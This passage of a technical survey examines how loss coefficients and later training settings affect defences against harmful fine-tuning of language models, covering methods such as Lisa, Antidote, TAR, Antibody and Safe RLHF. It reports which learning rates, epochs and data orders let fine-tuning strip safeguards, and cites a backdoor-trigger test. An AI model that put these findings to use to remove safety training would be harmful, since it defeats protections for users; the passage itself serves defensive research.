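*Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) trained circuit breakers as a baseline. It kept the schedule but trained for 500 steps, because preliminary experiments showed that its models needed longer training than the original circuit breakers paper claimed.

*HARC* (2026) used the official code on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. The Llama recipe trained Qwen too little, as the loss stopped falling while attacks still often succeeded. For Qwen, the developers therefore raised α to 32, the steps to 500 and the effective batch size to 64, and kept the same layers. If they used Adam, the higher α probably contributed least, but this can't be confirmed from the run because all three settings changed at once. The 500-step rerun doesn't isolate α either. In both cases, a comparison using the original settings would have made circuit breakers look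 weaker than they are.

How much training a model needs also depends on the method. *HARC* retrained RepBend, another activation-based defence, using the step counts from RepBend's original paper, 450 for Llama and 300 for Qwen. RepBend's loss subtracts the squared distance between the model's activations on unsafe prompts and their original values, which rewards the model for moving them as far as possible. That term has no lower bound, so extra steps can damage the model, as they can with GradDiff.

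## Defences against harmful fine-tuning: results that depend on the later training run

A developer who tunes RMU or circuit breakers controls every training run behind the finished model, but not the training that someone else may do later. Harmful fine-tuning is later training that removes a model's safety behaviour, by intention or by accident. It can happen on a hosted service, where customers upload examples and the provider trains the model on them, or after a developer has released the model's parameters for anyone to download. The developer of a defence still chooses its loss coefficients, but the learning rate, number of epochs and amount of data in the later run depend on someone else's task. The defence has to work across those settings too.

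### Four defences at five learning rates

Huang, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2024), in *Antidote*, measured this dependence and named it the "hyper-parameter sensitivity issue". They tested two defences that change the safety training and two that change the customer's run:

- Vaccine disturbs the model's activations during safety training, in the direction that does the most damage, so that the model learns to stay safe when later training shifts them.
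- RepNoise pushes the activations for harmful text towards random noise, which leaves later training less to recover.
- Lisa alternates between safety examples and the customer's examples, with a penalty on moving far in either phase.
- LDIFS penalises changes in the activations for the customer's data, compared with the original safe model.

Huang and colleagues first trained Llama-2-7B on 5,000 safety examples. They then trained it for 20 epochs on 5,000 customer examples, of which a fifth were harmful and the rest were mathematics problems from GSM8K. To calculate the harmful score, they gave the model 1,000 malicious instructions and measured the percentage of its answers that an automatic moderator flagged as unsafe. Each cell gives the harmful score, then the accuracy on mathematics, both in percent. The last row is their own method.

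| Defence | Rate 0.0000001 | 0.000001 | 0.00001 | 0.0001 | 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.8 / 4.3 | 70.3 / 14.0 | 80.1 / 23.1 | 77.8 / 21.9 | 79.8 / 23.3 |
| Vaccine | 46.5 / 1.8 | 66.0 / 10.9 | 79.4 / 25.5 | 80.6 / 24.2 | 77.5 / 25.8 |
| RepNoise | 52.5 / 4.8 | 70.1 / 12.6 | 79.0 / 24.9 | 80.2 / 23.5 | 75.5 / 24.7 |
| Lisa | 52.3 / 4.0 | 55.0 / 5.7 | 64.4 / 13.6 | 73.2 / 21.9 | 77.3 / 24.7 |
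| LDIFS | 53.2 / 4.0 | 56.1 / 4.8 | 59.0 / 5.4 | 68.5 / 6.1 | 78.5 / 14.1 |
| Antidote | 53.5 / 4.1 | 61.8 / 11.2 | 65.6 / 17.5 | 65.3 / 16.1 | 68.8 / 20.4 |

A provider can't solve the problem by insisting on weak training. At the lowest learning rate, the undefended model solves only 4.3% of the mathematics problems. Raising the rate a hundredfold lifts accuracy to 23.1% but also raises the harmful score by 27 points. Without a defence, still higher rates don't improve accuracy further, so the customer doesn't need them, but moderate rates already make the model more harmful. Limiting the number of epochs doesn't solve the problem either, since a single undefended epoch at a rate of 0.0001 gives 21.0% accuracy and a harmful score of 76.5.

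Lisa and LDIFS show the sensitivity most clearly, though part of their apparent protection comes from slower learning. At a learning rate of 0.00001, Lisa's harmful score is 15.7 points lower than the undefended model's, but its accuracy is also much lower. An undefended run at a tenth of that rate reaches about the same accuracy (14.0%) with a harmful score of 70.3, so Lisa's advantage at equal accuracy is about 6 points. LDIFS reaches that accuracy only at the highest learning rate, where its harmful score of 78.5 is worse than with no defence.

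Lisa's results can also change abruptly with the number of epochs or the amount of customer data. At a learning rate of 0.0001, going from five to ten epochs raises the harmful score from 54.8 to 71.5 and accuracy from 4.5% to 21.7%. On a task of labelling sentences as positive or negative, going from 2,000 to 3,000 examples raises the harmful score from 54.0 to 64.3 and accuracy from 49.5% to 91.2%. Lisa settings tuned for one customer may therefore prevent the model from learning the task of a second customer with less data.

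Calling Vaccine and RepNoise "sensitive" overstates how well they worked in this test. At every learning rate tested from 0.000001 up, both stay within 4.3 points of the undefended score, and with 1,000 test instructions chance alone can produce gaps of about 4 points. Their coefficients may have been wrong for this set-up. Huang and colleagues used the default strengths for Vaccine and Lisa, replaced RepNoise's defaults because those made training unstable, and ran a search only for LDIFS, over five values. Huang is also the first author of the Vaccine and Lisa papers, so he had little reason to make those methods look bad, though he may have wanted Antidote, which is also his, to compare well.

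### Repair after the customer's run

Antidote repairs the model after the customer's training, without changing that training. It scores each parameter by multiplying its size by the typical size of its input on harmful examples, then sets the highest-scoring share to zero. This takes about two and a half minutes, compared with 1.7 hours for the two training stages.

The result depends less on the later training run. The harmful score stays between 65.3 and 68.8 at learning rates of 0.00001 and above, and between 61.5 and 66.8 from one epoch to 40. But at a score of about 65, the model still answers most malicious instructions harmfully. The repair also makes the model worse at mathematics. Huang and colleagues report an average drop of 0.38 percentage points across learning rates, but the averages in their table differ by 3.46 points.

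Antidote has a hyperparameter of its own, the share of parameters to remove. On the sentence-labelling task, removing 1% gives a harmful score of 73.6 and an accuracy of 95.0%. Removing 15% gives 58.9 and 91.1%, and removing 25% gives 57.0 and 80.1%. Huang and colleagues write that they didn't tune the share for each dataset, but they list 20% as the default and 5% for mathematics. Their results for the default setting also match those they report for 10%, so it is uncertain which value they used in the headline comparison. A provider can at least tune this setting after training, when each attempt takes minutes.

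### Putting the later run inside the loss

Repair is impossible once the parameters are public. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, instead try to prepare the model for later training. Their method, TAR (tampering attack resistance), has the objective:

L_TAR(θ) = λ_TR · mean over simulated runs of L_TR(θ′) + λ_retain · L_retain(θ)

θ stands for the model's parameters and θ′ for the parameters after a simulated harmful run that starts from θ. L_TR is therefore low only if the safeguard survives the run. L_retain combines the ordinary loss on harmless text with a penalty on changed activations, like RMU's retain term.

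At each of 750 steps, the program simulates 64 steps of later fine-tuning and measures L_TR at points during the simulation. It then applies the resulting gradients to the starting parameters, as if the simulated run had only shifted the model by a fixed amount. One trial contains 48,000 simulated steps, which may be why Tamirisa and colleagues report so few coefficient values.

The choice of L_TR again raised the problem of a loss with no lowest point. Earlier work had negated the loss of the simulated run, which can make training diverge. Even with a limit on the negated loss, TAR raised the simulated run's loss only in the first few steps, and the loss soon fell again. For hazardous knowledge, Tamirisa and colleagues instead maximise entropy, a measure of how evenly the model spreads its probability over possible next words. Entropy has a maximum, and maximising it eventually extended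 the protection to all 64 simulated steps.

They set λ_retain to 1 throughout. λ_TR is 4 for biology and cybersecurity, 3 for chemistry and 0.1 for a version that protects refusals, where L_TR is a different loss on another scale. For biology on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, they also report one alternative value. All figures are accuracies in percent, and the last column averages 26 kinds of later training run:

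| | General knowledge (MMLU) | Hazardous biology | Hazardous biology after later training |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 67.3 | 70.5 | 70.5 |
| λ_TR = 1 | 62.5 | 29.3 | 39.9 |
| λ_TR = 4 | 54.7 | 28.1 | 35.2 |

The caption gives the improvement in resistance from λ_TR = 1 to 4 as nearly 10%, but the difference is 4.7 points. λ_TR = 1 provides 87% of the protection of λ_TR = 4 (30.6 of 35.3 points) with 38% of the loss in general knowledge (4.8 of 12.6 points). A developer who required at least 60% on MMLU would reject the published setting. Both values give useful protection, which is mild evidence of stability, but two values are not enough to show where the working range ends.

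Which runs were simulated mattered more than the coefficient. When Tamirisa and colleagues left out one kind of simulated run, the average after later training rose from 35.2% to 44.9%. Longer simulated runs, up to the 64 steps they settled on, made the protection last longer. Resistance was less consistent for some learning rates and forms of training that the simulation hadn't covered. So TAR widens the range of later runs that a model can withstand, but the developer has to guess what that range should include.

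Later training can also reverse a ranking. In the refusal tests, circuit breakers had the lowest attack success rate of five models before further training, at 1.4%, and the highest afterwards, at 84.8%. The TAR model's rate rose from 31.4% to 63.9%, which was the lowest of the five after further training. But before the further training, TAR was less safe than the ordinary Llama model that Tamirisa and colleagues had built it from, which had a rate of 14.7%. TAR also scored lower than that Llama model on the conversation test MT-Bench, at 6.3 compared with 8.1.

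### The order of the examples

The developer also cannot control the random seed of the later run. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, warned that small changes in seeds or test configuration can alter how durable a safeguard appears. They found, for example, that TAR's resistance over 1,000 steps of later training varied with the order of the training examples.

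Tamirisa and colleagues confirmed this in an updated version of their paper and traced the earlier, steadier results to a software bug. A Hugging Face data loader had replaced their chosen seeds with a default one, so the test runs used only data orders that had already occurred during TAR training. Changing the seed in such a set-up doesn't produce a new order, so close agreement between repeated runs isn't evidence of stability.

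After the correction, Tamirisa and colleagues repeated one test with five different orders. The runs agreed for about 500 steps and then diverged. The researchers now average every result over three replicates with different seeds. They also found that a significant amount of forget-set material in their retain data had left the model vulnerable to certain inputs. They cleaned the data, retrained with the same hyperparameters, and report that the vulnerability disappeared.

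Three replicates are an improvement, but an average is poorly suited to this purpose. If a safeguard fails under one data order in five, there is a 51% chance that the failure appears in none of three random replicates, while someone who trains the released model ten times has an 89% chance of seeing it at least once. Reporting the worst run from a larger set of repeats would be more informative.

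TAR's protection also has to hold when customers fine-tune the model for harmless purposes. When Tamirisa and colleagues fine-tuned the biology-protected model on economics texts, its accuracy in economics rose from 59.7% to 64.7%, while its accuracy on hazardous biology rose only from 28.1% to 30.1%. This result is encouraging for the setting they tried, which was two epochs at a learning rate of 0.000002. That rate is a tenth of the lowest one in the simulated biology runs, so the test doesn't show what would happen if a customer had a more demanding task.

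### Defences with wider ranges

The strongest claim of a wide range for a loss coefficient comes from Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AsFT*. Their method applies to hosted services, because the provider adds a penalty to the customer's training:

L = L_task + λ‖PΔW‖²

ΔW is the change that fine-tuning makes to the model's weights. The alignment direction is the difference between the safe model and the base model it was made from. P removes the part of ΔW that lies along this direction, so the penalty discourages all other changes, which Yang and colleagues expect to include the harmful ones.

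Yang and colleagues report that any λ from 0.1 to 10 works. The harmful score falls as λ rises, and accuracy remains stable until λ passes 10. This hundredfold range is much wider than the range for GradDiff on TOFU, where doubling λ could spoil the result. It is mathematically plausible. If the customer's data pull the weights with a steady gradient g, the penalised change settles at g/(2λ), which shrinks smoothly as λ grows, and there is no threshold beyond which training diverges. However, Yang and colleagues set no numerical limits for an acceptable result. They are also testing their own method, as are the developers of the other defences here.

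Yang and colleagues also found that AsFT kept harmful scores low across more customer learning rates than did SafeInstr and BEA, two defences that rely on safety data. SafeInstr adds safety examples to the customer's data, and BEA ties refusals to a hidden trigger.

Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Antibody*, work on both stages of a hosted service. During safety training, they add a second loss that measures how much a small step towards harmful answers would lower the loss on harmful examples. If this quantity is small, later harmful training has little slope to follow. The weight on this term is recalculated at every step:

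λ_t = max(0, (a − g_s·g_a)/‖g_s‖²)

Here g_a is the gradient of the ordinary safety loss, g_s is the gradient of the added loss, and a is the minimum progress the step must make on the added loss. If the safety gradient already makes that much progress, λ_t is zero. Otherwise, λ_t is just large enough to make up the difference. With a = 0, the formula removes the part of the safety gradient that opposes g_s, as PCGrad does. With a constant weight, the method reduces to an earlier defence called Booster.

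Antibody's results depend on more than its adaptive weight. On mathematics problems with Llama-2-7B, the adaptive weight alone cut the harmful score from 23.9% to 13.0%, while Booster's constant weight reached 9.1% with almost the same accuracy. Antibody beat Booster only after a change to the customer's run, which lowered the score to 4.4% by reducing the influence of an example when the model assigns a higher probability to a refusal than to the answer given. An extra refusal loss during safety training then lowered the score to 1.2% but added another fixed coefficient.

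The full Antibody method held up over a wide range of later training runs. Nguyen and colleagues report that its harmful score stayed below 10% from 10 to 100 epochs, while Booster's rose significantly. Antibody also remained stable at higher learning rates than Booster, although its harmful score climbed once the rate reached 0.0001. Huang and colleagues use that rate by default in their tests, so Antibody's stable region ends at about the learning rate of their main comparison.

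The 10% figure doesn't hold for every task. When Nguyen and colleagues trained for 100 epochs on AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions, Antibody's harmful score was 24.2%, compared with 36.9% for Booster and 11.4% for Lisa. Lisa's accuracy was close to Antibody's. The test used one seed, but the gap of almost 13 points between Lisa and Antibody is large enough to take seriously.

The two studies also show how much results can depend on conditions that a short description leaves out. Both fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on GSM8K for 20 epochs at a learning rate of 0.00001, with a fifth of the data harmful. Without a defence, the harmful score was 80.1% for Huang and colleagues and 23.9% for Nguyen and colleagues. With Lisa, the scores were 64.4% and 5.9%. Huang and colleagues used five times as many customer examples, and the safety training, harmful data and test instructions also differed. The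 two studies would give readers very different ideas of whether Lisa is good enough to use.

### Harmless fine-tuning of image models

In *SPQR*, Alam, Saadi and colleagues (2025) benchmark safety methods for text-to-image models, partly on whether safety survives later training. They fine-tune versions of Stable Diffusion on harmless pictures and check whether unsafe images return. Many safety methods broke down. Most of the more robust ones held up better when the later run trained LoRA, a small set of added parameters, than when it changed the whole model. Because image models work differently, this is only indirect evidence about language models.

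Their overall score is the harmonic mean of safety, prompt adherence, image quality and robustness, where

robustness = 1/(1 + exp(Δh))

and Δh is the increase in harmfulness after fine-tuning. The unit of Δh has an enormous influence. Suppose a method scores 0.9 on the other three measures and harmfulness rises by 5 percentage points. If Δh is 0.05, robustness is 0.49 and the overall score is 0.74, almost the same as the 0.75 for no change at all. If Δh is 5, robustness is 0.007 and the overall score drops to 0.03. The formula for safety treats harmfulness as a percentage, which suggests the second reading, and in that case even a small loss of safety after fine-tuning would outweigh everything else in the ranking.

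## Safe RLHF: fixed weights against weights adjusted during training

Antibody recalculates one of its loss weights at every training step, while most of the other defences keep theirs fixed. Researchers have also replaced fixed weights with ones adjusted during training in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a more widely used kind of safety training. In RLHF, people compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, and developers train a reward model to predict which answer people prefer. The language model then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) makes high-scoring answers more likely.

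### Two coefficients in ordinary RLHF

The reward model only approximates what people want, so a language model that chases its score too far can end up with answers that score well and read badly. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model, based on the KL divergence. OpenAI added a further term for its InstructGPT models, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). Training maximises

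mean over prompts of [r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x))] + γ · mean over pre-training text of log π(x)

Here r is the reward, and π and π₀ are the probabilities given by the current model and the starting model. The last term keeps the model good at predicting ordinary text. OpenAI added it because RLHF had worsened results on public tests, including the reading comprehension tests SQuAD and DROP.

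They set β = 0.02 and γ = 27.8 after varying each. On the model with 1.3 billion parameters, any γ of 20 or more repaired the damage on these tests but lowered the reward somewhat. The value 27.8 seemed to work for every model size up to 175 billion parameters. Human ratings barely depended on γ but were more sensitive to the KL coefficient β. Ratings were best with β at around 0.01 to 0.02, and poor at both 0 and 2. A larger β could not replace the pre-training term, because with γ = 0 even β = 2 left some of the damage.

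Other published values of β range widely. Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) gives 0.001, chosen after "a variety of hyperparameter scans". *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021) reports 0.02 for most runs, chosen to give a KL divergence that the developers considered reasonable. *SuperHF* (2023) reports results for ten values in an RLHF baseline, with the highest average reward at 0.2 (−1.85, compared with −2.86 at 0 and −2.13 at 0.4). For *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025), the developers still tuned β by hand, picking from eight values between 0.0001 and 1. The choice of β doesn't always matter, though. In *Echo Chamber* (2025), small models trained on mathematics performed about as well with β = 0 as with 0.001.

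These values are hard to compare because β depends on the scale of the rewards. For a fixed reward model, and without the pre-training term, the ideal result gives each answer a probability proportional to π₀(y|x) · exp(r/β), so doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β. If one answer scores 1 point more than another, its relative probability is multiplied by about 150 at β = 0.2 and by about 5 × 10²¹ at β = 0.02. Real training stops long before it reaches the second figure, so with a small β, the learning rate and the number of steps largely determine how far the model moves.

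### A limit on average harm

A single reward for both helpfulness and safety leaves the balance between them to the people who compare the answers. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) separated the two. Their annotators ranked answers once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness, and labelled each answer safe or unsafe. The helpfulness rankings trained a reward model R. The harmlessness rankings and the labels trained a cost model C, which gives harmful answers a positive cost and safe answers a negative one. The formula 1/(1 + e^(−C)) converts a cost into an estimated probability of harm, which is 50% at a cost of 0 and about 5% at −3.

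Ideally, no answer would have a cost above zero, but reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee this for every possible answer. Dai and colleagues limit the average cost instead:

maximise J_R = mean R, subject to J_C = mean C + d ≤ 0

With d = 3, the average cost must be −3 or lower. A model can meet this limit and still give some very harmful answers. For example, if 95 answers have a cost of −4 and 5 have a cost of 10, the average is −3.3.

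To enforce the limit, Dai and colleagues use a Lagrange multiplier λ, a coefficient that rises when the model breaks the constraint and falls when the model satisfies it with room to spare:

minimise over the model, maximise over λ ≥ 0: −J_R + λJ_C

In this formula λ multiplies the safety term, so raising it favours safety, whereas the λ in the first section favoured usefulness. The program alternates between training the model at the current λ and updating λ with the rule

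λ_new = λ · exp(α λ J_C)

where α is a step size. It estimates J_C from a moving average of recent costs. With d = 3, α = 0.04 and a starting λ of 1, three updates might go as follows (the average costs are invented):

| Update | Average cost | J_C | λ before | λ after | Share of weight on cost, λ/(1 + λ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 5 | 1.00 | 1.22 | 55% |
| 2 | −1 | 2 | 1.22 | 1.35 | 57% |
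| 3 | −5 | −2 | 1.35 | 1.21 | 55% |

The last column is the weight that matters in training, because the program divides the combined loss by 1 + λ.

Dai and colleagues applied Safe RLHF to Alpaca-7B in three rounds. On the evaluation prompts, human annotators judged 53.08% of the original model's answers harmful, compared with 2.45% of the final model's. They also judged the final model more helpful. These gains come from the whole procedure, including new annotations in each round and prompts that researchers wrote to draw harmful answers from the previous model, so they don't measure the benefit of adjusting λ.

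### The comparison with seven fixed weights

Dai and colleagues tested that benefit in a separate experiment by training models on the fixed combination R − νC, which they call reward shaping, with ν = 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 and 100. GPT-4 then compared each model's answers with those of Alpaca-7B. At weights of 0.5 and below, and of 5 and above, training improved one aim at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 gave a better balance but still did worse than Safe RLHF. The paper plots the win rates without printing the numbers, so the size of the advantage is uncertain.

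This is modest evidence for adjusting the weight during training. It comes from one model with seven billion parameters and one automatic judge, and the paper reports no repeats with other seeds. The experiment also tried only two fixed weights between 0.5 and 5, where the best one probably lies.

Theory gives a reason to expect that a good fixed weight exists. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) shows that, for fixed and bounded reward and cost models, the constrained problem reduces to finding a single number, λ*. A developer who knew λ* could use it as a fixed weight from the start and aim for the same optimum. The concave fronts on which weighted sums fail don't arise here, because the theory allows every possible way of assigning probabilities to answers, including mixtures of two models. A real network trained for a limited time may not reach this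 optimum, so adjusting the weight during training could still help, but the theory doesn't imply that fixed weights must perform worse.

The two methods may also have differed in their KL penalty. Safe RLHF splits the penalty between reward and cost before dividing by 1 + λ, which keeps its strength at β/2 for any λ. The reward shaping formula doesn't include this division. If the fixed-weight runs used the same β and didn't divide, their KL penalty relative to the other terms matched Safe RLHF's at ν = 1 but was about 50 times weaker at ν = 100. Some of the damage at high weights could come from this weak KL penalty rather than from a poor balance between helpfulness and harmlessness.

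*BeaverTails* (2023) applied the same method to the same model, Alpaca-7B, a few months before *Safe RLHF* came out. The two papers also share authors, so *BeaverTails* isn't an independent test. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) applied the update rule to models that also take images.

### New settings in place of the old one

An adjusted weight removes the need to choose λ but introduces a threshold, a starting value and a step size. Dai and colleagues changed all three between rounds, along with the weight on their version of the pre-training term:

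| Setting | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold for average cost (−d) | 0 | −3 | −3 |
| Starting λ | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Step size α | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Pre-training weight γ | 8 | 2 | 1 |

They don't describe how they found these values. The fixed-weight method had seven trials, but the search budget behind Safe RLHF is unknown.

The step size α can matter a great deal, because the update rule also has λ in the exponent. Suppose the model keeps breaking the limit by 5. Starting from λ = 1, seven updates raise λ to 1.5 with α = 0.01, but to about 1,750 with α = 0.04. If J_C then fell to −2, a single update would cut λ from 1,750 to practically zero, and it would grow back too slowly to be useful. This should not happen in a working run, because the model becomes safer as λ rises, but the published rule has no ceiling to prevent it. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement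 Learning* (2026) keeps its multiplier between 0 and a chosen maximum, which adds another setting.

Even moderate updates can oscillate. For example, suppose a model has one adjustable number x, a reward of x, and a cost of x − 1 that must not exceed zero. The solution is x = 1 with λ = 1. If each step adds 0.1(1 − λ) to x and 0.1(x − 1) to λ, the two numbers circle the solution, and their distance from it grows by about 64% in 100 steps. λ keeps rising until x has fallen below the limit, then keeps falling until x is above it again. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) proposes "optimistic" updates to reduce this behaviour. A common version, which uses twice the current gradient minus the previous one, shrinks the distance in this example by about 40% over the same 100 steps. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) returns to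 a fixed penalty to enforce the constraint.

The threshold may also need tuning. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) adjusts a multiplier in direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of answers without a reinforcement learning stage. A looser threshold made the model more helpful and less harmless, as expected. The developers chose 1.495 because it gave a good trade-off, which is much like choosing λ by trial. Their adaptive stage took only 20 training steps, but it started from a model they had already trained with λ fixed at 2.

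A clear advantage of a threshold is that people can argue about its meaning. A hospital and a games company could discuss what rate of harmful answers each would accept, but neither could say much about whether λ should be 1 or 2. The cost model limits the precision of such a discussion. In the third round of Safe RLHF, it classified about 86% of test answers correctly as safe or unsafe, so an average cost of −3 is only an estimate of the harm people would find. A developer who replaces the cost model may also need a new threshold.

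### Constraints in unlearning

Researchers have applied the same idea to unlearning, placing the limit on either the forget objective or the retain objective. *Constrained Entropic Unlearning* (2025) lowers the forget objective subject to a limit ε on the retain loss, and raises the weight on retention, λ, whenever the retain loss exceeds ε. The first stage is an ordinary fixed-weight run that trains the model fully at a starting value λ₀, which the developer still has to choose. Later stages alternate single updates to the model and to λ.

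*SAUL* (2026) puts the constraint on forgetting, minimising the retain loss while requiring an average forget loss of at least α. This addresses the problem with GradDiff's unbounded loss, because raising the forget loss above α does not improve the objective. The threshold also has a fairly concrete meaning, since a loss of 4.6 corresponds to a probability of 0.01. As with average cost, however, the mean can hide failures. A model that gives half the answers a probability of 0.9 and the other half 0.0001 has an average loss of about 4.7, so it meets a threshold of 4.6 but still remembers half of the forget set. One version of *SAUL* uses a margin-based loss whose threshold relates directly to the model's predictions.

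For image generators, *Unlearning in Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that using constraints gives a much better trade-off between retention and unlearning than an unconstrained baseline. Its theory describes the best possible solution but doesn't yet guarantee that training converges to it.

### A safety critic that sets the KL weight

Goel, Maji and Mazumder (2026), in *Learning to Stay Safe*, adjust the weight according to the risk of each batch of examples, with no limit on average harm. Their method defends a model during a customer's fine-tuning, using the loss

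L = (1 − β_t) · L_task + β_t · L_KL, with β_t = 0.1 + 0.8s_t

L_KL penalises moving away from the original safe model. A safety critic provides the risk score s_t, between 0 and 1. The critic is either a simple classifier applied to the model's activations before the model writes an answer, or a separate language model that scores finished answers. The KL term has a ninth of the task's weight at s_t = 0 and nine times the task's weight at s_t = 1.

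They compared the method with ordinary fine-tuning and with constrained fine-tuning, which holds the first words of each answer close to the original model's. The figures are attack success rates on HEx-PHI, in percent:

| Training data | Model | Ordinary | Constrained | Critic-controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All harmful | Qwen2.5-3B | 96.9 | 14.0 | 9.1 |
| All harmful | Llama-3.2-3B | 96.3 | 6.7 | 6.7 |
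| General instructions, 5% harmful | Qwen2.5-3B | 89.3 | 10.0 | 8.0 |
| General instructions, 5% harmful | Llama-3.2-3B | 79.0 | 7.0 | 3.0 |
| Mathematics, none harmful | Qwen2.5-3B | 14.0 | 20.0 | 13.3 |
| Mathematics, none harmful | Llama-3.2-3B | 10.7 | 1.3 | 1.0 |

The reduction from ordinary fine-tuning is large when the data contain harmful examples. But in a grid search on the all-harmful data, fixed weights did just as well as the critic, with rates of 9.3% for Qwen and 6.7% for Llama at a KL weight of 0.9 and a task weight of 0.1. This is unsurprising, since a good critic should score every batch of that data as risky and keep β_t near 0.9. Adjusting the weight can help more on mixed data, where a fixed weight of 0.9 would also limit learning from harmless examples. Goel and colleagues took their limits of 0.1 and 0.9 from the same grid search, so the adaptive method still depends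 on a search over fixed weights.

The mathematics test gives little evidence about any loss of usefulness, because four of the five models in the study solved fewer problems after ordinary fine-tuning on mathematics than before it. Staying close to the original model therefore helped with both safety and accuracy. On the instruction data with 5% harmful examples, the critic-controlled models won slightly fewer comparisons for answer quality than the ordinarily fine-tuned ones (69% against 72% for Qwen2.5-3B).

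The method seems robust to the learning rate. Goel and colleagues report low attack success on Qwen2.5-3B at four rates from 0.0000002 to 0.0002, whereas constrained fine-tuning became much less safe at the higher rates.

They warn that abrupt changes in the weights can make training unstable, and suggest replacing s_t with a moving average. This adds a smoothing setting and delays the defence. If the average keeps 90% of its previous value at each step, a jump in risk from 0 to 1 raises β_t only from 0.1 to 0.18 on the first harmful batch, and the smoothed risk doesn't pass one half until the seventh batch.

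A strong KL weight also preserves the original model's faults. In one test, the training data paired ordinary harmful requests with refusals, and harmful requests containing a secret trigger with harmful answers. Before training, Qwen2.5-7B answered 17.0% of the ordinary harmful requests harmfully. Ordinary fine-tuning reduced this to 3.3%, because the model learned from the refusals, but the critic-controlled version reduced it only to 12.3%. When the trigger was present, the critic-controlled version did better, giving harmful answers to 13.0% of requests, compared with 93.3% for ordinary fine-tuning.

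## Under-tuned baselines: preference optimisation and ordinary fine-tuning

Goel and colleagues' adaptive method would have looked better than it was if they had not run a grid search over fixed weights. The same problem arises when researchers compare new variants of direct preference optimisation (DPO) with the original, or defences with ordinary fine-tuning on harmless data.

### The DPO loss and the role of β

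DPO trains a model on prompts that each have a preferred answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻. Its loss is

L_DPO = log(1 + e^(−βm)), where m = log(π(y⁺|x)/π₀(y⁺|x)) − log(π(y⁻|x)/π₀(y⁻|x))

As in RLHF, π and π₀ are the probabilities given by the current and starting models. The quantity m starts at 0 and grows as training shifts the model towards the preferred answer.

The coefficient β serves the same purpose as the KL penalty in RLHF. The gradient with respect to m has size β/(1 + e^(βm)), so it shrinks as m grows. It drops to a fifth of its initial value at m = 22 when β = 0.1, but only at m = 220 when β = 0.01. If the whole change comes from a rejected answer 200 words long, each word becomes about 10% less probable in the first case and falls to a third of its original probability in the second. Pan, Shen and colleagues (2025) note in *Pre-DPO* that a large β can limit the model's improvement,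 while a small one can let the model degrade.

With Adam, β barely affects the size of the first steps because it multiplies the whole gradient. The learning rate controls how fast m grows, and β controls when the gradient shrinks, so a developer needs to tune them together.

### What a poor setting costs

In *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of both settings on five Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They scored chat quality partly by Elo, a rating based on pairwise comparisons of answers. For the four-billion-parameter model, the best and worst combinations were about 295 points apart, so the best would win about 84.5% of comparisons with the worst. DPO improved on the starting model by only 176 points, and the worst combinations left the model below its starting point, so a rival method that changed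 nothing would beat DPO run with those settings.

Validation loss is a poor guide for avoiding such settings. Choosing the combination with the lowest loss gave, on average, a result about halfway between the best and the worst, and for the smallest model it picked the worst combination on the chat tests. One reason is that losses at different values of β aren't comparable. The same model, with m = 20, has a loss of 0.60 if β = 0.01 and 0.13 if β = 0.1. But when Mahadik and colleagues compared learning rates with β held fixed, the agreement between loss and test scores still ranged from clearly positive to clearly negative.

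The best learning rate also depends on the test. On the four-billion-parameter model, a learning rate of 0.0000004 was best for chat, and one five times as high was best for tests with fixed answers, such as mathematics problems. Good settings didn't transfer reliably to other model sizes or preference data, so a team that copies DPO settings from an earlier paper may be running a weak baseline. A full search isn't always necessary, because test scores after 20% to 30% of a run helped predict the final ranking.

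### Comparisons with a search for each method

In *Towards Improved Preference Optimization Pipeline*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) suspected that earlier research had underestimated the importance of tuning and left baselines too weak. They tried eight learning rates, from 0.000001 to 0.000008, and several values of each method's own coefficients.

They also proposed an addition to DPO. Because the loss depends only on the difference m, training can make the preferred answer less likely as long as the rejected one falls further. Their extra term penalises such a fall once it exceeds a set budget δ:

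λ · max(0, log(π₀(y⁺|x)/π(y⁺|x)) − δ)

The grid for DPO contains 16 combinations, while the grid with this term contains 80, because it also covers five values of δ. The term still brought no consistent gain. Chen and colleagues added it to three methods and tested each on two models and two benchmarks. The score rose in five of the twelve comparisons, fell in six and stayed the same in one. They acknowledge that the term doesn't significantly improve performance, but it lets the model reach similar scores with a smaller fall in the probability of preferred answers.

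Chen and colleagues claim a larger gain from better preference data. With Llama-3.1-8B, the new data raised DPO's win rate on the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark from 58.1% to 73.1%, and they tuned both versions. With Mistral-7B, the win rate rose from 38.1% to 67.8%, but the lower figure comes from a public model that they hadn't tuned, so some of that 30-point gain may come from tuning.

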